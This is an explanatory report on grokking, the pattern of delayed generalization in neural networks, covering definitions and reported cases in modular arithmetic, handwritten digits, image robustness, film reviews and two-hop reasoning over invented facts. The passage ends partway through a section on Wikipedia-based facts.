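# Grokking beyond arithmetic: the reported cases in vision, language and regression, and whether one mechanism explains them

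## What is grokking, and what counts as a case of it?

Grokking is when a machine-learning model fits its training examples early, does badly on new examples for a long time afterwards, and then comes to do well on them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking* after seeing it in small neural networks learning tables of arithmetic. They took the word from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it means to understand something completely. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) traces the behaviour to earlier work, from 2020, by Blanc and co-authors on matrix sensing (recovering a matrix from a limited set of measurements) and on simplified shallow networks. Researchers have since reported grokking in image classifiers, language models and linear regression, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term.

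### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes an input, such as a picture or an arithmetic problem, and uses the weights to produce an answer. To train a network, researchers collect inputs whose correct answers they know and split them into a training set and a test set. They use the training set to adjust the weights, and the test set to measure how well the model does on examples that had no influence on it. (Many papers, including the first one on grokking, report results on a "validation set", which this report treats as the same thing.) A model that does well on the test set is said to generalize.

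Two scores measure how well a model does. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Loss is a finer measure of how far the answers are from the correct ones. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A right answer at 90% confidence therefore adds less to the loss than a right answer at 50%. For regression, where the answer is a quantity, the usual loss is the average squared error, and there is no accuracy to report. A model overfits when its loss is low on the training set and high on the test set. In the extreme case, it works like a lookup table that has the right answer for every training example and nothing useful for any other input.

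Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the training loss. At each step the computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that helps. Weight decay adds a constant pull towards zero. If θ stands for the whole list of weights, L for the training loss, η for the step size (the learning rate) and λ for the strength of the decay, then one step is

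θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) − ηλθₜ

The last term shrinks every weight by the same small fraction, ηλ. Once a model fits its training data, the middle term is close to zero, and the decay may cause most of the remaining change in the weights.

Papers on grokking often refer to two other quantities, the weight norm and the initialization scale. The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights and is the square root of the sum of their squares. The initialization scale, α, is the factor by which an experimenter multiplies the default random starting weights, so a network with α = 8 starts with eight times the usual weight norm.

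### The first report

The tables that Power and colleagues used list the results of an operation on two symbols. In addition modulo 97, for instance, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The network trains on a random share of the equations and has to fill in the missing results. Each number appears as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 13 comes after 12. The network can learn such structure only from how the symbols combine in the training equations. The networks were small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models), with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols.

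Their best-known run is on division modulo 97, with half of the table, about 4,650 equations, used for training. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step one million. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 10,000, ten times longer than the network needed to fit its training data, would have concluded that it had only memorized the equations.

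Power and colleagues designed that run to show how late generalization can begin, so they switched off weight decay and raised the training budget to a million steps. Most of their other experiments ran for 100,000 steps with weight decay λ = 1 and learning rate η = 0.001, so decay shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step. The most famous example of grokking therefore happened without weight decay, which is a problem for any theory that treats decay as necessary. Gning and Dohmatob (2026) have since proved, in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, that a simple model can grok without decay, and that too much decay can keep it from ever reaching a given test accuracy.

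In Power and colleagues' 2022 experiments, weight decay reduced the amount of data that networks needed to generalize. On the task of composing permutations of five objects, networks needed less than half as many training examples with weight decay as with most of the other changes tried, such as adding noise or altering the learning rate. Decaying the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less. They concluded that a preference for small weights explains some, but not all, of the benefit.

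The delay depended heavily on the share of the table in the training set. On the same permutation task, with 25–30% of the table in the training set, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. Almost all of the extra delay came from later generalization, since the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the data shrank. With larger shares, the training and validation accuracy curves ran close together and there was little delay. Grokking was typical near the smallest dataset from which a network would generalize within the training budget, an amount now known as the critical data size. For a few operations, no amount was enough. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized up to 95% of the table and still could not fill in the rest.

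### Three criteria for a strict case

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that the field has no strict definition. People tend to find a case more convincing when the gap is longer, when training performance is nearly perfect and when the late jump is abrupt. To compare cases across very different kinds of model, it helps to fix three criteria:

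1. The model fits its training set early, with training accuracy near 100% or training loss near its minimum.
2. Test performance stays poor for much longer than the fitting took.
3. Test performance then becomes good, and not merely better than it was.

Xu and colleagues require a proof of grokking to establish the same three stages, and they argue that earlier theoretical work left at least one of them unproven. One earlier proof showed that a network overfits after a single step and eventually reaches perfect test accuracy. But it did not rule out that test accuracy began improving at the second step, which would leave no meaningful delay.

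Most excluded cases fail the second criterion. For example, a classifier whose test accuracy rises from 90% to 95% late in training does not meet it, because its test performance was never poor.

Abruptness is not on the list, because it depends too much on the choice of score. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a model whose probability for the correct answer rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question. If a wrong answer is still slightly more probable each time, accuracy is still zero. A little more steady improvement then makes accuracy jump to 100%.

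Papers put different numbers on "early" and "much longer". *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) counts a run as grokking if it passes 90% accuracy on both sets within 100,000 steps and the second crossing comes at least 1,000 steps after the first. Zhao uses the ratio of the two crossing times, with the same accuracy threshold for both sets. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay from 99% training accuracy to 98% validation accuracy. It counts a model size as grokking consistently if all ten runs, each with a different random seed, show any delay above zero.

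These rules can disagree. A run that crosses 90% on the training set at step 50,000 and on the test set at step 51,500 counts as grokking under Liu and colleagues' rule, although the ratio of the two step counts is only 1.03. The same rule excludes a run that crosses at steps 100 and 1,000, although its ratio is ten and it looks much more like the original. Any of the rules would classify the division run as grokking, since its ratio is around a thousand. For weaker cases, the whole curve is more informative than the label, preferably with the loss shown beside the accuracy.

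For regression, the definition has to use loss alone. Xu and colleagues define the delay as the number of steps between the last step at which the training loss is above a small value ε and the first step at which the test loss drops below a value c, where c is at least as large as ε.

### Looser uses of the word, and double descent

Zhao warns against applying the word to every late improvement in a validation curve. Much of the literature is more generous than that.

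The mildest extension of the term "grokking" is to a late fall in test loss. In regression this is the only possible evidence, and it may well meet all three criteria. In classification it is weaker evidence, because cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the loss can fall late in training just because the model assigns less probability to its wrong answers, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

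Other researchers use "grokking" for late robustness. In these cases, accuracy on the ordinary test set rises early and levels off, and the model only later becomes resistant to adversarial inputs, which are inputs slightly altered to make it fail. Such a case meets the second criterion only if the adversarial inputs replace the ordinary test set. Jeffares and van der Schaar treat late robustness as an extension of the original idea, along with late gains on data from outside the training domain.

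A third use of the term covers late gains on benchmarks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Li and colleagues, who announced "the first empirical evidence of grokking in large-scale LLM pretraining". They based this claim on generalization appearing at different times in different subject areas, often well after the training loss has converged. It is much less obvious what fitting the training set means in LLM pretraining than for a table of sums.

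Finally, some language models succeed late on sentences with a structure that their training text never used in that way. These tests are out-of-distribution, meaning that the test cases differ in kind from the training cases. The arithmetic tests are in-distribution, since the training and test equations are drawn at random from one table and the test set contains only what Zhao calls "missing entries of a finite table". Failure on the other half of a multiplication table is more puzzling than failure on a new kind of sentence, which may occur because the training data did not determine how to treat it.

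Grokking resembles double descent, which Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) documented in image and translation models in *Deep Double Descent*. In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak at about the point where the model can only just fit its training data, and falls again as the model grows or training continues. In grokking, the first fall is essentially missing, and test accuracy stays poor until long after the model has fit its training data. Power and colleagues suspected for this reason that the two are distinct. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argue in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that they are one phenomenon, and point to a small early bump in test accuracy on the division task, where the network quickly learns that zero divided by anything is zero.

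### Two things to explain

A theory of grokking has to account for memorizing and generalizing solutions that fit the training data equally well. In an example from Zhao, the training set for addition modulo 5 consists of 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table with these three entries is a memorizing solution, the rule of addition is a generalizing one, and both have zero training loss. They differ only on pairs outside the training set, such as 2 + 4, where the rule gives 1 and the table has no entry.

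One thing to explain is why training ends at the generalizing solution even though the networks have enough room to memorize. When Power and colleagues scrambled the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations, their networks still reached 100% training accuracy, including on the scrambled equations.

We also need to explain why the generalizing solution comes so late. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the same tasks with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. Some settings produced grokking, and others produced what they call comprehension, in which the network generalizes with little or no delay. In one transformer, heavy dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) cut the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and eliminated the delay. Because a network can generalize without the delay, the two need separate causes, or at least separate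 arguments.

Much of the early research addressed the first question. For example, it is now well known that networks can learn modular addition by treating numbers as angles on a circle, but this doesn't explain why learning that solution takes a hundred thousand steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) begins with this criticism. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) also notes, for several of the proposed mechanisms, whether each concerns the delay, the generalization or both.

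The delay may have more than one part. Gning and Dohmatob distinguish three events: fitting the training data, learning a useful feature, and reaching high test accuracy. In their model, the weight on the one informative feature can come close to its ideal value while leftover weights on irrelevant features still keep test accuracy low. The test accuracy curve looks much the same in either case, so a long flat stretch might mean that the network has yet to learn the useful feature, or that it has learned the feature but other weights are keeping accuracy low.

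## Does grokking occur in image classifiers?

Image classifiers can grok in the strict sense, but the clear cases come from experiments in which researchers deliberately delayed generalization by training networks on a small part of a handwritten-digit dataset, starting with unusually large weights. With more ordinary settings, classifiers do well on new images soon after they fit their training images. Some of them become resistant to adversarial inputs much later, which is grokking only in a looser sense.

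### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on MNIST by cutting the training set to 1,000 randomly chosen images and raising the initialization scale α above its default of 1.

The network had three layers of weights, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The loss was squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy, and the target for each image was ten numbers, with a 1 for the correct digit and a 0 for the others. The network fit its training images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later.

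Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, report timings for a close copy of this experiment, with α = 8 and no weight decay. Training accuracy rose sharply at around step 100 and levelled off between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy stayed low until about step 100,000 and peaked at about step one million. The run meets all three criteria, but with a smaller relative delay than the division run. Test accuracy took 10 to 100 times as long to peak as training accuracy took to level off, compared with around a thousand times for division.

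With the default starting weights, training and test errors are both low. Liu and colleagues mapped how this changes by training networks at many fixed weight norms and with many sizes of training set. After every step, they rescaled the weights to their starting norm, so that training could change only the weights' direction. When the training set is small and the norm is well above the default, training error stays low but test error is high, so a network that starts there can memorize the images and remain unable to generalize. In their theory of grokking, the delay in generalization is the time that weight decay or some other pressure takes to reduce the norm.

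More data widens the range of weight norms at which test error is low. A larger training set therefore shortens or removes the delay before generalization, even with large starting weights. As the training set shrinks towards a critical size, the time to generalize rises steeply, as it does in modular arithmetic. Below that size, no weight norm gives a low test error.

A reviewer suspected that the result depended on squared error, so Liu and colleagues reran the experiment with cross-entropy. They still found a delay, but only after raising α to 100. Test accuracy rose to 30–40% early on, stayed flat for a long time and then climbed to about 75%, while training accuracy remained at 100%. They consider it fair to call this grokking. It is a weaker case than the first one, since 30–40% is already well above the 10% expected from guessing, and 75% is a modest score for MNIST.

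### Why the effect is weak for images

Liu and colleagues admit that enlarging the starting weights seems a bit artificial, since modular arithmetic groks without it. They attribute the difference to how much each task depends on learning a good representation, an encoding of the inputs that makes the answer easy to work out. The symbols in modular arithmetic are arbitrary, so a network with a poor encoding can only guess at unseen equations, whereas pixels are much more informative even before training. They estimate that a network with a poor representation would still score 95% on MNIST but only at chance on arithmetic, while a good representation would bring either score to 100%.

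To test this, they blended each MNIST image with an ideal version of itself in which every pixel has the value of the digit. The ideal version of a handwritten 2, for example, is a 28-by-28 grid of 2s. The blended input is

R = m·R_raw + (1 − m)·R_ideal

where m = 1 gives the original picture and m = 0 gives the answer away. They trained networks on such inputs for a range of values of m and of the weight norm. The training and test losses both depended only very weakly on m, so the raw pixels were already close to an ideal input.

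They did the same for addition, blending random codes for the numbers with codes that represent each number k by the value k. The training loss also depended only weakly on the blend, but the test loss depended on it strongly. A network can therefore fit the training sums with almost any encoding, and the training loss pushes it only weakly towards the one that generalizes.

Liu and colleagues ran the pixel test on all 60,000 training images, but networks don't grok MNIST with that much data. With 1,000 images, the raw pixels might be much further from ideal. The test is therefore good evidence about why ordinary training on MNIST shows no delay, but weaker evidence about the reduced version, where grokking does occur.

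A more recent result fits their view that the task matters more than the type of input. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in image-generating diffusion models, but the rule they had to learn was modular arithmetic.

### Deeper networks and other signs of grokking

In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) repeated the digit experiment with networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers, using α = 8 and a weight decay of 0.01. With 5,000 training images, the deeper networks generalized later, partly because they took longer to fit the training images. With 7,000 images, the 4-layer network generalized without a significant delay. The test accuracy of the two deeper networks rose along with training accuracy, levelled off, and then rose sharply again after training accuracy had peaked. Because their test accuracy had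 already improved before the plateau, these runs fit the second criterion less well than the original digit experiment does.

Fan and colleagues conclude that deep networks are more susceptible to grokking than shallow ones. The difference could also arise because α = 8 is a much bigger change for a deep network. If we ignore the constant terms added at each layer, multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by 8 multiplies its output by 8 for every layer, or by about 4,000 for 4 layers and 69 billion for 12. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe experiments in which rescaling a network's output was enough to control the delay, so depth itself may not be responsible. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found no steady trend with depth.

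The more useful result from the deep networks may be about feature rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's outputs vary. In the runs with a single late rise in test accuracy, Fan and colleagues found that feature rank began to fall at about the time test accuracy began to rise. In the two-stage runs, it fell, rose during the first improvement and fell again during the second. The weight norm declined smoothly, and along nearly the same curve, for training sets that led to very different test results. Feature rank is therefore a much better indicator than the weight norm, but the evidence is a correlation, and a lower rank may not cause generalization.

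Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, looked for other quantities that change when the digit network groks, again with 1,000 training images and α = 8. (The text of the paper describes the loss as cross-entropy, but its list of settings gives squared error. Squared error seems more likely, given that Liu and colleagues needed α = 100 to get a delay with cross-entropy.) Golechha proposed three measures:

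- Activation sparsity is the share of neuron outputs that fall below a small threshold. It levelled off just before test accuracy began to rise.
- Absolute weight entropy is −Σ|w| log|w|, summed over the weights w in a layer. It stayed flat while the network was overfitting and fell sharply as it generalized.
- Approximate local circuit complexity is the amount by which the network's output probabilities change when a random 10% of the weights are set to zero. Golechha takes a low value as a sign of stable internal representations, and so of generalization.

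In another of Golechha's experiments, adding 30% dropout completely removed the delay. In a third, Golechha rewarded large weights instead of penalizing them, and the network still grokked while its weight norm kept rising. This is a problem for theories that explain grokking by a shrinking norm.

Large starting weights also matter outside MNIST. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) examines networks trained on data from a simple model of magnetism, in which each point on a grid has a spin pointing up or down. The networks' weights became sparser as they grokked, and this depended on both weight decay and the size of the starting weights. With default starting weights and no decay, sparsity did not change and the networks did not grok.

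### Losing generalization again

Most of the digit experiments stopped at 100,000 steps. Prakash and Martin continued theirs to ten million and found that test accuracy peaked at around step one million, then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. Their follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), reports the same pattern in a small transformer trained on modular addition. It describes both collapses as a return to chance, but the digit network's 50% is well above chance, which is 10% for ten digits.

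Weight decay prevented most of the drop in test accuracy. In an otherwise identical digit run with a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed near that peak for the rest of training. The large collapse on digits has therefore appeared only when nothing limited the growth of the weights.

Prakash and Martin think the cause is a small number of extreme weights. To detect them, they shuffle all the entries of a layer's weight matrix, which destroys any pattern among the weights but keeps their values. The shuffled matrix's eigenvalues should fall within a range that random matrix theory predicts. They call an eigenvalue far above that range a correlation trap, and even a single enormous weight can produce one. In the 2026 paper, they found no traps in the digit network after 100,000 or one million steps, but an average of 7.5 in its first layer after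 ten million. One weight in that layer had reached about −14.8. The pattern of pixels to which the first layer responded most strongly was a smooth ring at peak accuracy, but resembled an 8 after ten million steps. They interpret this as the network memorizing particular training examples.

Traps can occur without collapse. The run with weight decay also ended with traps, two in the first layer and one in the second, but its accuracy hardly fell. The number of traps may matter more than their presence.

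Anti-grokking also makes Golechha's measures harder to interpret. Prakash and Martin found that absolute weight entropy fell sharply during the collapse, just as it does during generalization. Activation sparsity continued to rise, and approximate local circuit complexity stayed low. So although all three measures change around the time of grokking, a researcher tracking them would not be able to tell that the network was getting worse at classifying new images.

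As Fan and colleagues mention, Lyu and co-authors described "misgrokking" in 2023, a precedent for the anti-grokking that Prakash and Martin present as a new discovery. It occurred in a simple kind of linear network whose test accuracy reached 100% and later dropped to nearly 50%. The image evidence for anti-grokking so far comes from one architecture and one small subset of MNIST, a limitation Prakash and Martin acknowledge.

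### Late robustness in ordinary classifiers

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) make a much broader claim in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. Their main example is a ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer image network, trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used the full training set, the default starting weights and no weight decay. Their one notable departure from common practice was to leave out batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each neuron during training.

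This network's accuracy improved late on adversarial images, but not on ordinary test images. Humayun and colleagues made the adversarial images by altering test images with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss. It repeats this several times (ten for CIFAR10), keeping every pixel within a fixed distance ε of its original value. Accuracy on these images began to improve after about 10,000 training steps, and by step 200,000 it was almost as high as on unaltered images.

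Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness. They also found it in simpler convolutional networks on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, in a ResNet18 on larger photographs, in a small network on MNIST and in a language model trained on Shakespeare. The result is surprising because none of these networks had trained on adversarial images, and some earlier work had suggested that robustness reduces ordinary accuracy.

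#### Local complexity

Their explanation starts from the geometry of ReLU networks. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input. For all inputs that switch on the same set of neurons, the network reduces to one linear formula, f(x) = Ax + b. The network therefore divides the space of possible images into regions, each with its own A and b, and some neuron switches on or off at each border between regions. Local complexity measures how densely these borders are packed around a given image.

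Counting the regions exactly is impractical for a large network, so Humayun and colleagues estimate the density as follows:

1. Around an image x, choose P random directions v₁, …, v_P at right angles to each other, and take the points x + rvᵢ and x − rvᵢ for each one. They usually set P = 25 and r = 0.005, which gives 50 points very close to the image.
2. Feed all the points into the first layer, and count the neurons that are on for some points and off for others. The border of each such neuron cuts through the neighbourhood of the image.
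3. Pass the points on to the next layer and count again, and so on through the network.
4. Average the result over about 1,000 images.

They compared this estimate with an exact count of the regions in a small network trained on MNIST, and the two changed similarly during training.

Local complexity typically goes through three phases. It first falls, unless the starting weights are enlarged. It then rises, generally until the network has fit its training data, as borders accumulate around the training and test images. In the last phase, which Humayun and colleagues call region migration, it falls again as the borders move away from the images and gather near the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes from one class to another.

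They observed the migration directly in an MNIST network with α = 8 by counting regions in flat, equal-area slices of image space. Late in training, two slices near the decision boundary contained about 123,000 and 88,000 regions, while two further away contained about 33,000 and 32,000. With fewer borders near an image, the network behaves linearly over a larger area around it, which earlier research had linked to robustness.

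In Humayun and colleagues' experiments, the final fall in local complexity always began before the delayed improvement in robustness or ordinary test accuracy. They say they have no theory of why the migration happens so late, so local complexity describes the delay more than it explains it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that the measure is sensitive to settings that researchers have to tune for each architecture. For the larger photographs, for instance, Humayun's team reduced r from 0.005 to 0.0001.

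#### Do networks "always" grok?

The title overstates the results, even if late robustness counts as grokking. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalization to their CIFAR10 networks, delayed robustness either did not occur or came much later. They argue that batch normalization pulls the borders between regions towards the training data, which works against the migration. In a ResNet18 with batch normalization trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising and they saw no sign of migration. They say that almost all modern high-performing networks use batch normalization, so the exception covers a large share of the image classifiers in use.

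In the networks with default starting weights, only the adversarial results could count as grokking, because ordinary test accuracy was not delayed.

There is also some reason to doubt that late robustness and late generalization have the same cause. More training data speeds up both, and both appeared in the same run of the MNIST network with α = 8. But weight decay and depth seem to affect them differently. Weight decay usually shortens the wait for generalization, whereas raising it from 0 to 1 on MNIST delayed robustness. (On CIFAR10, the direction of weight decay's effect on region migration depended on the amount.) Deeper MNIST networks became robust sooner in these experiments but generalized later in those of Fan and colleagues.

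#### Is the robustness real?

PGD can make a network look more robust than it is. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails if the gradient is close to zero, even when a small change to the image would fool the network. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives an example of a training method that performed well against PGD but much worse against other attacks.

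Gradient masking is a particular concern after very long training. With cross-entropy, a network can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in answers that are already correct. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe how this can make the outputs so extreme that rounding makes the gradient exactly zero. An image network in that state would appear to become robust late in training, the same pattern Humayun and colleagues observed.

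Two pieces of evidence make pure gradient masking less likely. Local complexity, which doesn't depend on the loss or its gradient, also indicates that the networks became smoother around the images. Humayun and colleagues also found that robustness to AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that includes one that needs no gradients, increased during delayed generalization. Pure gradient masking remains possible, since *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a form of masking that can mislead AutoAttack too. A more demanding test would use attacks designed for these particular networks.

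## Does grokking occur in small networks trained on text, facts and grammar?

Small networks trained on facts can grok in the strict sense. The clearest case is a transformer that had to combine pairs of invented facts. It learned its training questions early but needed about 50 times as many steps to answer new ones. The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. A network trained on film reviews generalized late, but only with enlarged starting weights. On grammar tasks, networks improve late on a new kind of sentence, which is grokking only in a looser sense.

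### Film reviews

Liu and colleagues used the same setup for text as for handwritten digits, with little data and large starting weights. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDb dataset. With 1,000 reviews, α = 6 and a weight decay of 1, the network overfit within 100 steps, but its test accuracy began to rise only around step 1,000. The rise was less sharp than on digits, and Liu and colleagues call the signal weak.

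With default starting weights and no weight decay, the network generalized early and improved little after fitting the training reviews. The delayed run differed in both settings, so it isn't clear how much of the delay came from its starting weights alone. With the full dataset, training and test error depended on the weight norm in much the same way, so under Liu and colleagues' theory, large starting weights would not produce grokking there.

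If grokking depends on having to learn a good representation, as Liu and colleagues argue, film reviews are a poor place to look for it, because a single word such as "terrible" is already a strong clue to whether a review is positive. Facts about invented entities are a better place to look, because arbitrary symbols give no clue to the answer.

### Two-hop questions about invented facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated random facts about 2,000 invented entities. Each fact links one entity to another through one of 200 relations, as in "Ada's teacher is Ben". Every entity has 20 such facts, for 40,000 in total.

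A two-hop question chains two facts. If Ada's teacher is Ben and Ben's birthplace is Leeds, the answer to "Ada, teacher, birthplace" is Leeds. Ben, who links the two facts but does not appear in the question, is called the bridge entity. In the data, every entity and relation is an arbitrary symbol, and the network must produce the answer without writing out any intermediate steps.

The training set contained all 40,000 facts, plus two-hop questions built from 95% of them, the "ordinary" facts. The other 2,000, the "isolated" facts, appeared on their own but never as part of a two-hop training question. The main run had 7.2 two-hop training questions for every ordinary fact, or about 274,000 in total, which is 38% of all those that the ordinary facts allow. The in-distribution test used the remaining 62%, so it resembled the arithmetic experiments, in which a network has to fill in the missing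 part of a table.

The network was a standard eight-layer transformer trained with a weight decay of 0.1. It reached 99% accuracy on the training set at about step 14,000, and until then its accuracy on new two-hop questions never exceeded 9.2%. Its accuracy on those questions became nearly perfect only after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many. This run meets all three criteria. The 9.2% is still poor, although it is far above the 0.05% expected from picking one of 2,000 entities at random.

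The delay disappeared when the training set included more of the possible two-hop questions. With 18 two-hop questions per ordinary fact, about 95% of those possible, the network answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training set. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the ratio of two-hop questions to facts, not to the amount of data.

The result seems robust. When Wang and colleagues gave each entity a two-part name, the network still generalized but took longer. Larger networks followed the same pattern in fewer steps. Two other teams saw the same delay in similar networks (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*). When Ye and colleagues removed all the single facts from training and left only two-hop questions, the network still generalized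 to new combinations, but much later.

Wang and colleagues found grokking on a second task, comparing entities. The network learned the values of 20 attributes, such as age, for 1,000 entities, and then had to give the relation between two of them, such as "younger" or "older". It answered new questions well only after training far beyond the point of overfitting.

In a harder version, the network never saw the attribute values of some entities and had to infer them from comparisons with others. It scored 99.3%. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then leading language models, scored at most 37.3% with the facts supplied in their prompts, where guessing would give 33.3%. The comparison was uneven, because the small network had trained on these facts at great length, and it is now mainly of historical interest, since both language models are long out of date.

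### How the network chains two facts

Wang and colleagues used two methods to work out how the network answers two-hop questions. At each layer, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every symbol in its input. One method, the logit lens, takes the operation that normally turns the last layer's hidden state into an answer and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The operation scores each possible symbol, and the highest-scoring one is the symbol that the hidden state most strongly encodes.

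A hidden state can encode something that has no effect on the answer, so they also used causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the network on a question, such as "Ada, teacher, birthplace", and record the hidden states.
2. Run it again with one symbol replaced, as in "Ada, employer, birthplace", choosing the replacement so that the answer changes.
3. Repeat the first run, but swap in one hidden state from the second run, and check whether the answer changes.

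The share of questions for which the answer changes is a measure of how strongly that state affects it. Wang and colleagues applied both methods to 300 training questions at many points in training, and found the following circuit:

- **Up to layer 5**, the network looks up the first fact. The hidden state at the position of the first relation ("teacher") comes to encode the bridge entity, Ben. At the position of the second relation, the network carries "birthplace" forward without using it yet.
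- **From layer 5 to layer 8**, the network combines Ben with "birthplace", looks up the second fact and produces the answer, Leeds.

The first half of the circuit develops before the second. When the network had just fit its training set, the bridge entity was already present in layer 5 but had very little effect on the answer. Its effect grew as the network began to generalize. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network first memorizes an answer for each combination of three symbols, and only gradually learns the second lookup.

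Ye and colleagues found the same gap between encoding an entity and using it. With the logit lens, they could read off the bridge entity for ordinary facts 92% of the time while the network was still only memorizing. They then moved the hidden state from one question to another to test whether the network could still use it. If the state for Ben goes into the question "Carl, doctor, employer" and the network answers with Ben's employer, the state works as a reusable representation of Ben. This almost never happened before the network generalized, but it did afterwards, mainly with states from the middle layers.

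They also found that hidden states for the same bridge entity became more alike across questions as test accuracy rose. In larger networks, and on three-hop questions, the states became alike early but accuracy improved only gradually. A consistent representation therefore seems necessary but not sufficient, because the network also has to learn to use it.

### Combining isolated facts

Wang and colleagues' network could recall each isolated fact, but its accuracy on two-hop questions combining two of them was still zero after two million steps.

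Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also tested questions that combine an isolated fact with an ordinary one, and both teams found that the order of the two facts matters. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for a standard transformer and for one whose upper four layers share their weights with the lower four.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Transformer with shared layers |
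|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Near-perfect, after a delay | 100% |
| Isolated | Ordinary | Improves, after a longer delay | 97% |
| Ordinary | Isolated | Fails | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails | 84% |

The circuit explains the pattern because a standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so it needs one copy of a fact in its lower layers for the first lookup and another in its upper layers for the second. Storing a fact in the upper layers helps on the training questions only if that fact comes second in at least one of them, and isolated facts never do.

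Ye and colleagues tested this by never using some ordinary facts as the second fact in a training question. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts second, while its performance on other questions did not change. Zhang and colleagues found that when the network recalls a single fact, the answer is already present by layer 5. The remaining layers only convert it into output, and a linear formula reproduces that conversion almost perfectly. Training on single facts therefore doesn't train the upper layers to look anything up.

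Wang and colleagues' network did generalize to isolated facts on the comparison task. For this comparison, the network can look up both attribute values at the same time in its lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

One remedy is to share weights between layers, so that the second lookup can use the same stored facts as the first. Wang and colleagues also tried this, and accuracy on combinations of isolated facts rose, though much more slowly than on ordinary combinations. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) examines multi-hop questions in recurrent-depth transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Venuto and Venuto (2026) report in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* that such networks can combine isolated facts, and can answer questions with more hops if they repeat the layers more times.

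Venuto and Venuto's own remedy changes only the training data. They added a copy of each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moves the fact to the position where the second lookup takes place. They added no two-hop questions about isolated facts. With 200 entities and 20 relations, a standard transformer then learned to combine isolated facts perfectly, again after a delay. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy also rose late but was still imperfect when training ended.

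The placeholder format helped only if ordinary facts appeared in it too. When Venuto and Venuto used it only for isolated facts, the network failed to combine those facts. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the ordinary facts link the new format to the two-hop training questions. Wang and colleagues' negative result was therefore due to how the training data presented the facts, not to a fixed limit of standard transformers.

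### Facts from Wikipedia

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to produce grokking with real facts. They started from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. It has only about one such question for every two facts, so they generated more facts and questions with a language model. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, they expanded 120 facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions. For questions that chain facts together, they expanded 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions.

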